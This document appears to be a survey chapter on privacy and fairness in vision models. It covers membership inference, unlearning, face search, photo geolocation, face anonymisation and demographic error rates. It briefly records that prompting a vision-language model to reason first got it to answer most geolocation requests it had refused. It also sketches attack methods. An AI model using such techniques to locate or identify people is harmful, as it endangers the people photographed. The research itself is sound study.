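De and colleagues showed in 2022 that careful tuning makes DP-SGD much more accurate than researchers had thought, especially after ordinary pretraining. The table gives their results except for the ImageNet model without pretraining. They reached 32.4% with that model, but the table gives 39.2%, which *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites as the best result.

| Private training images | Pretraining images, without protection | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 8 |
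|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 56.8% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | None | Not reported | 39.2% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B, a Google collection | 84.4% | 86.7% |

When De and colleagues fine-tuned the last of these models without the privacy guarantee, it reached 88.5%, so the guarantee at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by less than two points. But the guarantee does not cover anyone in the pretraining images. A developer can reasonably leave those images unprotected when they are harmless or their owners have agreed to their use. If they include private photographs from the web, the privacy risk has shifted to the people in those photographs, even if the model is highly accurate at ε = 1.

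The standard test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, also make the method look better than it is, because both consist mostly of photographs of everyday objects. Mokhtari and colleagues tested medical images, where privacy matters more and public pretraining images are less similar to the private ones. On EyePACS, a set of retina photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, their best private model had a diagnostic AUC of 69.3% at ε = 1 and 80.8% at ε = 8, compared with 83.6% for the same design without privacy. The best published model without privacy reaches 95.1%, so much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of model. Several techniques that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 gave no consistent benefit on the medical sets. The loss of accuracy from private training can also be larger for some groups of people than for others.

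### Encoders, vision-language models and image generators

Training hundreds of shadow models is feasible for CIFAR-10 but takes too much compute for large models trained on web data. Recent attacks on these large models rely on other traces of memorisation.

Contrastive encoders are backbones that learn without labels. Training pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same picture, such as two crops, and pushes apart those of different pictures. In *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three generations of one such method, MoCo. They measured usefulness by performance on later tasks, and leakage by the success of several membership attacks. More advanced encoders produced better features but leaked more. Jebreel and Sánchez's classifiers, by contrast, became more accurate and more private together, so a developer cannot assume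 that a better backbone leaks less. Sun and colleagues also devised an attack that uses only the length of the embedding, though they assume that the attacker already has part of the training set.

In *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) blurred each image and compared its embedding before and after. In LLaVA-1.5, an openly available vision-language model, blurring usually changed the embeddings of training images less than those of other images. The same difference appeared more weakly in the model's written answers, which matters because users of commercial models typically see only the answers.

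Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models*, used a single written answer to infer whether an image was in a model's training data. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the image and used CLIP to measure how well the description matched it. Descriptions of training images matched better, with an AUC of 0.821 on 300 training images and 300 other images.

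To test whether a model trained on a picture, *DistractMIA* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2026) inserts a small unrelated object into the picture and asks the model several times to describe the result. The descriptions should stay closer to the original scene if the model trained on that picture. On sets of ten images, either all from the training data or all from outside it, the attack averaged an AUC of 0.916 across three models, compared with 0.556 for the best earlier attack that used only written answers.

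Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Noise as a Probe*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) attacked models fine-tuned on a small set of pictures, as people do with personal photographs or an artist's work. The attacker takes the public model from which the target was built and runs it backwards on a picture that may be in that set, producing noise that still carries traces of the picture. The attacker then gives this noise and a caption to the fine-tuned model and measures how close the output is to the original picture.

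The attack had an AUC of 90.46% and found 21.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 96% of the candidates it flagged would be members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, that would fall to about 18%. The attacker needs to set the model's starting noise, which common programming libraries allow but many consumer services probably do not. The results do not apply to the large original models, where each picture has much less influence.

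### Membership, or just a different kind of picture?

A membership test needs pictures that were certainly not in the training set. For a model trained on billions of web images, the easy solution is to collect pictures that appeared after its release. But newer pictures may differ from older ones in camera, style or subject, so an attack could separate the two groups by these differences rather than by membership.

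This objection applies to much of the evidence on vision-language models. As Tang and colleagues state, the non-members in the Flickr benchmark they used date from after the models' release. Wu and colleagues used images from the same benchmark, as did Li, Lu and colleagues. Testing ten pictures at a time makes the problem worse, because averaging amplifies any consistent difference between the groups, whatever its cause. Tang and colleagues also used a benchmark in which the non-members are AI-generated counterparts of the members. That removes the difference in date but may introduce one between existing and generated pictures.

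*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) reproduced the effect by making most non-members noisier than the members. The model had higher losses on the noisy pictures, and the attack's AUC rose without additional memorisation.

A tester can check for differences between members and non-members by training a classifier to separate them without using the model under attack. If both groups come from the same source, this blind classifier should do no better than guessing. *FiMMIA* (2025) trained simple classifiers on features such as texture statistics and found severe differences in most of the recent image and text benchmarks it examined. LAION-MI, a benchmark for image generators, was mostly unaffected. Even so, *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) supplements LAION-MI with a new benchmark whose non-members are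 Flickr images from 2025 or later.

Some attacks identify more members than a blind classifier does. For three text-to-video models, *VidLeaks* (2026) reports that a blind classifier reached AUCs of 68% to 82%, which would look like a successful attack. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it found only 2.4% to 7.0% of members, while the actual attack found 12.0% to 49.6%. Some of that difference probably reflects real memorisation, although a stronger blind classifier might narrow it.

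The best remedy is to assign pictures at random to the training set or the held-out set, as Carlini and colleagues did. Lian and colleagues also split a common dataset, so the objection applies less to their results. *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for vision-language models with members and non-members from the same distribution. Its attack discards questions that general knowledge could answer, then hides an object in a picture and asks the model to choose it from several plausible ones.

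An outside auditor cannot randomise the training data of a finished commercial model. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) tries to estimate the scores that non-members would have received had they come from the same distribution as the training data. Such corrections require some non-members that resemble the members. Without a correction, a photographer who accuses a company based on a test result might be relying on a difference in the photographs' age rather than evidence of their use in training.

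### Can a model forget a picture?

Someone who finds their photograph in a training set can ask the developer to delete it, but deleting the file does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Retraining the model without the photograph is sure to remove its influence, but can be very expensive. Unlearning methods aim to produce nearly the same model as retraining would, at a small fraction of the cost. One approach trains the existing model for a few more steps to raise its loss on the unwanted photograph while preserving its accuracy on the other images.

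Researchers usually test unlearning with membership inference. If the method worked, an attack should be unable to tell the forgotten pictures from pictures the model never trained on. This test has the same weaknesses as other membership tests. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) requires the two groups to be indistinguishable without the model, and checks this by comparing their classes and training a classifier on their embeddings. Otherwise, comparing one family's holiday pictures with random photographs could indicate a failure even if the model had trained on neither. A difference in the other direction could hide a real failure.

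An attack's average accuracy can also hide the people who remain exposed. Suppose an attack confidently identifies ten of 1,000 forgotten pictures and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy across all 1,000 is about 50.5%, so close to chance that the forgetting appears successful, even though the people in those ten pictures are still exposed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that setting a separate threshold for each picture greatly strengthens membership attacks, so a forgetting method that passes a test with a single threshold may still fail against LiRA.

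An unlearning method can also go too far. If it raises the loss on a photograph far above the level expected from a model trained without that photograph, an observer can infer that somebody asked for its deletion. Tests should compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the photograph, which is practical for small image sets but rarely for large ones. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that unlearning has removed the influence of a particular person's images from a large model. Differential privacy with a small ε gives stronger assurance because it keeps each photograph's influence small during training.

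## Privacy of the people the model looks at

A second kind of privacy concerns what a vision model lets its user learn about a person from a new image, even if that person has nothing to do with the model's training set. Suppose a man photographs a stranger at a tram stop and gives the picture to a face search service. The service finds her on her employer's website, and he learns her name and where she works.

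Differential privacy does not protect someone whose photographs are not in the training set from being recognised, because it only limits how far the trained model depends on any one training record. A face model trained with a very small ε can still learn from thousands of other people how to tell whether two photographs show the same face, and then apply this to that person's photographs. Conversely, a chest X-ray classifier may leak which patients it was trained on, yet be useless for recognising anyone in the street.

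A service searches a gallery of photographs that is separate from the training set. Deleting the woman's picture from the gallery therefore takes effect immediately, without retraining, but another service can still collect the same picture from her employer's website.

### Searching by face

A face search computes the embedding of the new picture, compares it with the embeddings in the gallery and returns the closest. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) measures two errors. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return somebody. In investigations the similarity threshold is zero, so the system always returns the closest candidates and a person has to judge them.

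Searching a gallery of faces is much harder than making the single comparison at a passport gate. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching a gallery of 12 million people for someone who isn't in it would produce about 12 false matches. Keeping the false positive identification rate (the share of such searches that return any match) at 0.1% would require a false match rate of roughly 1 in 12 billion.

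Algorithms have still become good at it. In 2019 NIST reported that, with good portraits, the best ones failed to rank the right person first in just over 0.1% of searches of a gallery that size. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition, says that in searches of visa and border pictures its newest algorithm makes over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry.

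The low error rates in NIST's 2020 report come mostly from police portraits of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A snapshot taken at a tram stop will probably produce more errors, but the person searching can compare the candidates by eye and try a second picture. *Large image datasets* (2020) warned that anyone could use face search to identify the people in ImageNet's photographs for a small fee. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes doing so with public face search engines. Most of the people identified were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and professors.

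### Traits, health and relationships

A model can also estimate a person's age, mood or state of health from a picture. Testers compare its estimates with labels, so the test is only as reliable as the labels. A birth certificate can confirm an age label. The label for mood is often another person's opinion of the face, so a high score may only mean that the model's estimates match onlookers' opinions.

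Some health inferences work well under clinical conditions. For example, models can detect diabetic eye disease in retina photographs, but patients have those taken to get a diagnosis. Screening passers-by could reveal illnesses they have kept private and falsely label healthy people as ill. Suppose a model detects 90% of people with some illness from an ordinary photograph, wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, and 1% of the population is ill. Among 10,000 people, it flags 90 who are ill and 990 who are healthy.

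A picture can also reveal how the people in it are connected. *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) treats posture, distance and shared activity as clues from which a vision-language model can infer whether two people are friends, relatives, a couple or colleagues. Each clue may look harmless on its own, and software that searches only for faces and number plates would miss the combination.

### Where somebody took the photograph

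Removing the GPS coordinates from an image file does not hide where the picture was taken. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that broad features of the scene mostly help a model find the region, while small, distinctive details let it identify the street. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often use clues such as architecture, vegetation, street signs, number plates and rubbish-collection equipment.

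Geolocation accuracy is usually measured by the median distance between the guessed and true locations, and by the share of photographs located within some radius. The median can mislead when a model declines to answer. In Luo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had a median error of 0.40 km, compared with 4.63 km for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4o gave a usable answer for only 13% of the photographs. Californian law uses a radius of 564 metres to define precise location. GPT-4o located 6.0% of all the photographs within that radius, and Gemini located 19.7%.

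A model's refusal to answer is also weak protection. Prompting GPT-4o to reason about the visual clues first produced usable answers for 74% of the photographs it had previously failed to answer.

Newer tests use harder or more varied pictures. Shi and colleagues removed famous landmarks and direct clues to location from their test. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) used Flickr photographs and gave the models no search tools. The investigative group Bellingcat used only unpublished pictures, which the models could not have seen in training (Postma and Ramalho, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, 2026). In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let models move around in Google Street View and compared them with finalists of the GeoGuessr World Cup, where players compete to locate such scenes.

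| Test | Images | Best model result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 500, mostly from California | 19.7% within 564 m | 6.0% within 564 m (non-experts) |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 worldwide | 25.7% within 1 km, 58.5% within 25 km | None |
| Anthropic | 6,000 from Flickr | Median error 37 km, 23.7% within 1 km | Median error 151 km (top players, other images) |
| Postma and Ramalho | 52 unpublished | Over half within 25 km | None |
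| Mao and colleagues | 42 contest rounds | 207 km | 70 km (better of two finalists) |

Mao and colleagues calculated the distances in the last row from average game scores, so they are not medians. The game gives an error of d kilometres a score of 5,000 · exp(−d/1,492), so an error of 500 metres scores 4,998 and one of 5 km scores 4,983. This difference in distance hardly affects the score, but it matters a great deal to somebody hiding from a violent former partner. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, which rises by the same amount each time the error shrinks tenfold. Several models placed at least 10 of Postma and Ramalho's 52 photographs within a kilometre, but none came close to finding the exact spot reliably.

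Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. The evidence is indirect, because the human players it cites could move around in Street View scenes, while the models saw single Flickr pictures. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models excel on pictures like those on social media and struggle with plainer scenes, so the choice of images may favour the models. In Mao and colleagues' test, the finalists beat the models on the same places. The finalists had a map but only a minute per round, whereas the models had up to 40 steps. That test did not include the two models that led Anthropic's.

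It is still unclear whether the best model beats the best specialist. But few stalkers are specialists, and models already do far better than untrained people. In Shi and colleagues' test, an attempt cost about 17 cents.

### When accuracy is the problem

A better model usually scores better on robustness and may leak less about its training images, but it worsens privacy for the people it looks at. A 40% drop in search errors helps a border agency, but it also harms a woman whom a stranger photographs at a tram stop and then identifies by face search. Any advance that lets a model cope with dim light or a turned head has the same effect. Accuracy protects people only from wrong matches, such as one that leads the stranger to visit somebody else.

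Developers therefore cannot fix this problem by making the model better at its task. They can restrict who uses the model and for what, or someone can alter the picture before the model processes it.

### Hiding a face

*Visual Content Privacy Protection* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) sorts protections by whether they work against machines, human viewers or both. Blurring and pixelation are meant to work against both. Blurring smooths away the detail of a face, and pixelation replaces each square of the image with its average colour. A generative model can instead replace the face with a new one in a similar pose. People can also run a program called Fawkes on their own pictures before posting them. It makes changes too small for a viewer to notice, so that a recogniser trained on the altered pictures fails to identify the person in later, unaltered ones. This is the poisoning attack described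 in the section on security, carried out here by the person in the photograph.

*FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) ran two tests on seven methods of altering faces. In the first, a recogniser compared the altered face with an original photograph of the same person. In the second, the attacker trained a classifier to pick the right person from a group of one race and sex, usually 100 people, using pictures altered by the same method. For Fawkes, the classifier was also trained on altered pictures but had to recognise people in unaltered ones.

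| Method | Recogniser fails to match the pair | Classifier fails to pick the person |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17% | 15% |
| Pixelation | 93% | 96% |
| Half the pixels replaced with grey (DP-Snow) | 58% | 73% |
| Generated face (CIAGAN) | 39% | 97% |
| Generated face (DeepPrivacy2) | 76% | 94% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 2% | 31% |

Pixelation did best overall, but a face detector found a face in only 46% of the pixelated pictures. Pixelation also depends on large squares. DP-Snow's differential privacy guarantee, with δ at 0.5, is far too weak to stop recognition.

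Generated faces look natural and hide identity fairly well. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) reports better figures for three other methods. At a false match rate of 0.1%, recognisers matched 91% to 99.6% of the original faces, but only 0.1% to 1.7% after replacement. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues used a much looser threshold, which also accepts more pairs of strangers as matches, and this explains at least part of the difference from the DeepPrivacy2 result. The methods in the 2025 paper are reversible, so anyone who obtains the means of restoring a face can recover the original.

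Replacing a face also leaves other information about the person in the image. Software guessed the same sex before and after DeepPrivacy2 replaced the face in 84% of cases, and its age estimates changed little. The person's clothes, companions and the street behind them stay the same.

Fawkes was not designed for one-to-one comparison, so the 2% is a little unfair, but 31% in its intended setting is poor. Its protection may also not last, because a tracker can try newer recognisers on the altered picture long after it is published. Still, Fawkes is the only method in the table that the woman at the tram stop could have used herself, on pictures she posted, because the others depend on the man who took the photograph.

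### Unequal protection

Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues call a privacy method biased when its success rate for one group falls below a set share, such as 90%, of its rate for another. Against the face recogniser ArcFace, pixelation, Fawkes and two other methods protected Black men less well in both datasets that group people by race and sex. Most methods also protected men less well than women. Against the commercial recogniser Face++, the three face-generating methods protected white people least and Asian people most.

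Face++ also recognised Asian people least reliably in unaltered pictures, which suggests that people are harder to hide when a recogniser works well for them. ArcFace did not fit this pattern, because it recognised Asian men poorly in unaltered pictures and yet they were also poorly protected in altered ones. A developer therefore cannot call a method fair without naming the recogniser it has to defeat. Some people got no protection because Fawkes and CIAGAN often failed to find a face to alter, especially for Asian women and Black men.

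### Hiding a place and keeping pictures at home

Luo and colleagues found that when a street sign is blurred, models use the architecture and plants to locate the photograph. Shi and colleagues instead change a few small details so that they point to a false but plausible place. This cut the share of photographs located within 1 km from 25.7% to 3.8%, though attackers who accounted for the changes recovered some of the lost accuracy. The changes also make the picture untrue, so journalists cannot use this method.

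Jin and colleagues let users choose how much to reveal, such as the city but not the street, and then edit or remove the clues that give away more. The share of pictures located to within 500 metres fell from 40.2% to 14.6%. Editing the picture with an image generator alone lowered it to 17.4%, so the full procedure added little on this measure, though it also shows users which clues matter. Both defences use a vision-language model to find the clues, so the user has to trust that model with the original picture.

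Processing pictures on the device avoids sending them to a company. Some systems send only embeddings, on the assumption that these lists of numbers are anonymous. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) tested this by rebuilding faces from embeddings and asking people to find the same person among five candidate photographs. Based on the results, it called re-identification by eye "a very real threat". Keeping all data on the device protects people from outsiders, but not from the device's user. For example, glasses that recognise faces offline would still let the wearer identify a woman at a tram stop.

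### Two views of the stranger in the street

One long-standing view of privacy, which the American lawyer Alan Westin set out in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), is that people should control what others learn about them. *PoliteCamera* (2020) applies this view in a phone app. When somebody takes a picture, the phone alerts strangers nearby, and any of them can ask it to blur their face. The app needs a description of a stranger's features to find the right face, so anyone who wants to be blurred has to share some information about themselves. The scheme also fails if the photographer does not run the app.

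In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account, called contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information flows in a way that fits the norms of its setting. She describes a flow by the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. It fits the norms of medicine for a patient to send a retina photograph to her eye doctor, but not for the resulting diagnosis to reach her employer.

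The woman at the tram stop is a hard case for the control view. She chose to stand in a public place, and she may have agreed to have her picture on her employer's website. Anyone could see each piece of information, so a defender of the control view has to add a right over how others combine them. That right is hard to limit, since it could also cover a neighbour who recognises her and remembers where she works.

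Contextual integrity judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. People at a tram stop expect strangers to see their faces and forget them. If a man runs a face search on a woman he sees there, he can learn her name and workplace, which he would normally have had to ask her for. This breaks the norms of the street, even if every picture involved was public.

The weakness of this view is that norms change. If everyone wore glasses that named passers-by, people might come to expect it, and the objection would seem weaker. Nissenbaum replies that a new practice must also serve the values of the setting at least as well as the old one. Being able to move around a city unrecognised is plausibly one of those values, but people will disagree about others. For example, they may disagree about whether a woman who searches for a man's face before a first date is protecting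 herself or prying.

Control is easier for a developer to apply, because consent and deletion leave records that an auditor can check. Contextual integrity is better for judging which searches are wrong. By that standard, the man's search is wrong, but it can be acceptable for a hospital to use the same software, with the same error rates, to find the family of an unconscious patient who cannot consent.

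## Fairness: unequal error rates across groups of people

A face search may return the wrong name, and this mistake happens to some people far more often than to others. In computer vision, a fairness claim compares a stated error rate between stated groups of people, at the same threshold and on comparable pictures. "This model is fair" has no definite meaning unless somebody names the error and the groups. For example, a face recognition algorithm can wrongly reject men and women equally often, yet mistake one woman for another much more often than it mistakes one man for another.

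### Who pays for which error

At a passport gate, a false non-match delays the rightful holder, while a false match harms the state and the passport's owner. When a camera checks visitors to a football stadium against a watchlist, hardly any of them are on the list, so nearly everyone who risks a false match is a bystander, whom guards may question or turn away. In a police search, a false match can make a suspect of a stranger, and some have led to wrongful arrests. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides updated in December 2025, also describes a false match that benefits the person, in which a casino mistakes an ordinary visitor for a big spender and may offer them free hospitality.

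Differences in error rates between groups also depend on the task. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, object that critics of face recognition often cite two studies of a different task, guessing a person's sex from a photograph.

Some studies of ImageNet models measure fairness by how equal the accuracy is across object classes. This is a weak proxy for fairness across groups of people, because it doesn't compare those groups. A model that recognises 80% of ovens and 80% of buses gets a perfect score, even if it recognises 95% of the ovens in American kitchens and 40% of those in Nigerian ones. A model that confuses two breeds of terrier gets a poor score, although this mistake treats nobody unfairly. Comparing classes is still useful for finding objects that the model has learned badly.

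### Three ways to sum up a gap

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports false match rates for 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. Each comparison uses good portraits of two different people from the same group. Each algorithm's threshold gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, about 1 in 33,000.

Let r₁, …, r_n be the rates of n groups. NIST condenses them in several ways:

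- The worst-to-best ratio is the highest rate divided by the lowest.
- The ratio to the geometric mean is the highest rate divided by (r₁ · … · r_n)^(1/n). False match rates can differ by powers of ten, and a few very high ones would dominate an ordinary average.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how far the groups' rates differ from one another relative to their average. It is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when a single group suffers all the errors.

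With r̄ as the ordinary average, the Gini coefficient is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |r_i − r_j| / (2n(n − 1) · r̄).

Two invented algorithms show how these measures can disagree:

| Algorithm | False matches per 100,000 comparisons in four groups | Worst to best | Worst to geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.29 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.69 |

No group has a higher error rate with B than with A, and for two groups the rate is a tenth as high. Yet B ties with A on the first fairness measure and looks much less fair on the other two. A buyer who looked only at these measures could choose the algorithm that makes more mistakes, so reports have to include each group's actual error rate as well. NIST lists each algorithm's best and worst group rates next to the ratios. It also compares algorithms at the same overall error rate, which limits how far their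 group rates can differ in size.

### Dark photographs and shifted scores

False non-matches and false matches have different causes. According to NIST, false non-matches depend strongly on image quality. A camera may under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and if it isn't adjusted for height, it photographs the faces of very tall and very short people at an angle. The 2019 results fit this explanation. In police portraits, taken with a standard set-up, false non-matches were lowest for white and African American people. In hurried photos from border posts, they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Airports can therefore reduce this gap with better lighting and height-adjustable cameras.

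False match rates differ between groups even in excellent portraits, so better lighting would do little about them. They differ because an algorithm gives systematically higher match scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another. A small difference in scores can greatly change the false match rate because the threshold is far out in the tail of the scores. If strangers' scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above their average, the false match rate is about 0.00003. For a group whose average is half a standard deviation higher, it is about 0.00023, more than seven times as much.

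NIST names under-representation in the training images as one possible reason for the shift. Grother and colleagues found some support for this in 2019, when most algorithms had high false match rates for East Asian faces but a number of those developed in China had low ones. NIST adds that developers do not train their algorithms to equalise false match rates, so more varied photographs might not be enough.

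If a group with shifted scores also has higher scores for two photographs of the same person, it has more false matches but fewer false non-matches. A study that reports only false non-matches would then wrongly suggest that the group is at an advantage. In 2020, ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong*, a think-tank paper on the 2019 results, argued that the most accurate algorithms showed no significant bias. Among other examples, it cited 17 leading algorithms with false-negative (false non-match) rates of at most 0.49% for black women and 0.85% for white men. Those figures don't show whether black women had more false matches. Grother and colleagues ask for both error rates in every group at one fixed threshold, since most systems in use have only one threshold.

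### What leading algorithms do now

In 2019, Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million government photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. False positives were more common for women than for men, and for children and old people than for the middle-aged.

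Face recognition algorithms have become much more accurate, but large gaps between groups remain. NIST gives the example of a one-to-one algorithm from Innovatrics, set at a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

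Other algorithms do much better. The same slides compare how often searches for people who are not in the gallery wrongly return a match. The gallery holds about 350,000 people from eight groups, and the threshold is set so that one in 500 of these searches for Eastern European women returns a false match. With one algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Elsewhere, NIST highlights rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women and 19 times as high for West African women.

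The last two figures are hard to compare because the gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. Scaling both rates to the size of the Eastern European group turns the 200 for East Asian women into about 60 and the 19 for West African women into about 50, so the algorithms tell women apart about equally badly in both groups.

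NIST notes that some developers have addressed the gaps since 2019, and it advises users to "know your algorithm". In June 2026, Grother still listed demographics among the caveats to his statement that a recent leading algorithm will find a person who is in the gallery.

### From one comparison to a search

Because a gallery search makes so many comparisons, a tenfold difference between groups matters even when both false match rates look negligible. If the comparisons are independent, a search for a stranger returns nobody only when all N comparisons come out right. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

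1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With 10,000 people in the gallery, none of them the person in the photograph, and a false match rate of 0.00003, this is

1 − 0.99997^10,000 ≈ 0.26.

For someone from a group with ten times that rate, searched against 10,000 people from the same group, it is

1 − 0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.95.

The expected number of false matches rises tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 per search. The probability of at least one false match rises less than fourfold, but only because a probability cannot exceed one.

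The false match rate of a search depends on who is in the gallery as well as on the algorithm. False matches between people from different regions or of different sexes are generally at least ten times rarer than those within a group, so a person is most likely to be falsely matched when the gallery contains many people like them. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. About 18% of searches for women who are not in the gallery then return a match, compared with 0.8% of such searches for men. If equal numbers of men and women are searched, women account for about 96% of the false matches, although they are only a fifth of the gallery.

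An operator can reduce false matches by setting the threshold to suit the group with the highest false match rate, as NIST recommends, but this increases missed matches in every group.

The formula does not hold for every system. Some search algorithms adjust each score based on the other scores from the same gallery, and others use an index to avoid most comparisons. With some algorithms, the share of searches that return a false match stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST therefore wants search algorithms to be tested separately. In 2019, Grother and colleagues found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable differences in false positives between groups. This finding supports ITIF's optimism better than the false-negative rates do.

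The calculation also assumes a threshold, but many police searches don't use one. Without a threshold, every search for a person who isn't in the gallery returns false candidates, whatever the person's group, and the fairness of the outcome depends on the officer who reviews them. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people do this review poorly or with very uneven skill, and that the sex and race of both the reviewer and the person in the photograph can affect the result.

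### A test set with consent

NIST's demographic tests cover only face recognition and use photographs from government files. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI object that such collections often lack informed consent. They offer an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. They paid these people a median of 12 times the local minimum wage. Anyone pictured can later withdraw their images and keep the money.

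The participants reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so nobody guessed these from a face. Annotators marked 33 points on each body and face, and outlined 28 kinds of region, such as an arm or a piece of jewellery. This makes FHIBE usable for eight narrow tasks: locating the body's joints, outlining people, detecting people, detecting faces, labelling the parts of a face, comparing faces, reconstructing faces and sharpening low-resolution ones. It can also be used for the broader task of answering questions about pictures.

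Xiang and colleagues found the largest gaps between groups defined by several attributes at once, such as pronoun, age, ancestry and skin tone. Combining skin tone with ancestry showed much larger differences than using either alone, although many fairness tests use skin tone as a substitute for ancestry. Chance probably contributes to this pattern, because small groups produce more extreme averages, and half of the 1,234 most narrowly defined groups have nine images or fewer.

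To find the groups with the best and worst results, the team compared only groups of at least ten people and divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of pairs compared. Without this correction, fifty groups would form 1,225 pairs, of which about 61 would appear significantly different by chance. People aged 18 to 29, those with lighter skin and those with Asian ancestry appeared more often in the groups with the best results. People aged 50 or over, those with darker skin and those with African ancestry appeared more often in the groups with the worst.

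Individual models can depart from this trend, and a developer can't infer which group one model will do worst on from another model's results. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on light-skinned men of African ancestry, while MTCNN, another face detector, did worst on men of European ancestry with a medium skin tone and best on light-skinned women of African ancestry. ("Men" and "women" here mean people with the pronouns "he" and "she".)

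### Hair, beards and hidden limbs

The detailed annotations help explain some of the gaps. All three face comparison models in the study were less accurate for people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in their hairstyles. They suggest making the model robust to changes of hairstyle, so that developers don't have to keep collecting more photographs of a particular group. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. RetinaFace missed more men than women, partly because it had trouble with bald heads.

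These explanations rest on statistical associations between errors and attributes. A stronger test would change only the hair in a photograph and compare the faces again. A new haircut makes two photographs of the same woman less alike, which explains a false non-match, but it does not obviously explain why algorithms mistake two different women for the same person more often than they do two different men.

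The group for which a model is less accurate can depend on the test set. Models detected people with darker skin more accurately in FHIBE, but people with lighter skin more accurately in FACET, a set of web photographs. Xiang and colleagues identified pose, embraces, image shape and the number of visible body points as factors that affect detection. When they looked only at images with many visible body points, they found no significant difference between skin tones for the detector Faster R-CNN.

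An invented example shows how such factors can reverse a gap. Suppose a detector finds 98% of fully visible people and 80% of partly hidden ones, whatever their skin tone. If 10% of the darker-skinned people in a test set and 30% of the lighter-skinned ones are partly hidden, the detector finds 96.2% of the first group and 92.6% of the second. If the two shares were swapped, the gap would reverse. A carmaker should therefore test on street scenes like those its cars will encounter, and compare people who are hidden to the same extent. The result for Faster R-CNN does not prove that skin tone is irrelevant, since a smaller set of images makes a real difference harder to detect.

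### CLIP and BLIP-2

Xiang and colleagues also tested two older vision-language models, one of them CLIP. When CLIP had to choose among descriptions of a person's gender, it gave a neutral one with probability 0.69 to people who use "he" and 0.38 to people who use "she", as if men were the default. It often got the gender wrong for men with long hair. CLIP also tended to associate people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes. Covering the person improved its accuracy on indoor scenes and lowered it on outdoor ones, which is fairly direct evidence that it used the person as a cue to the scene.

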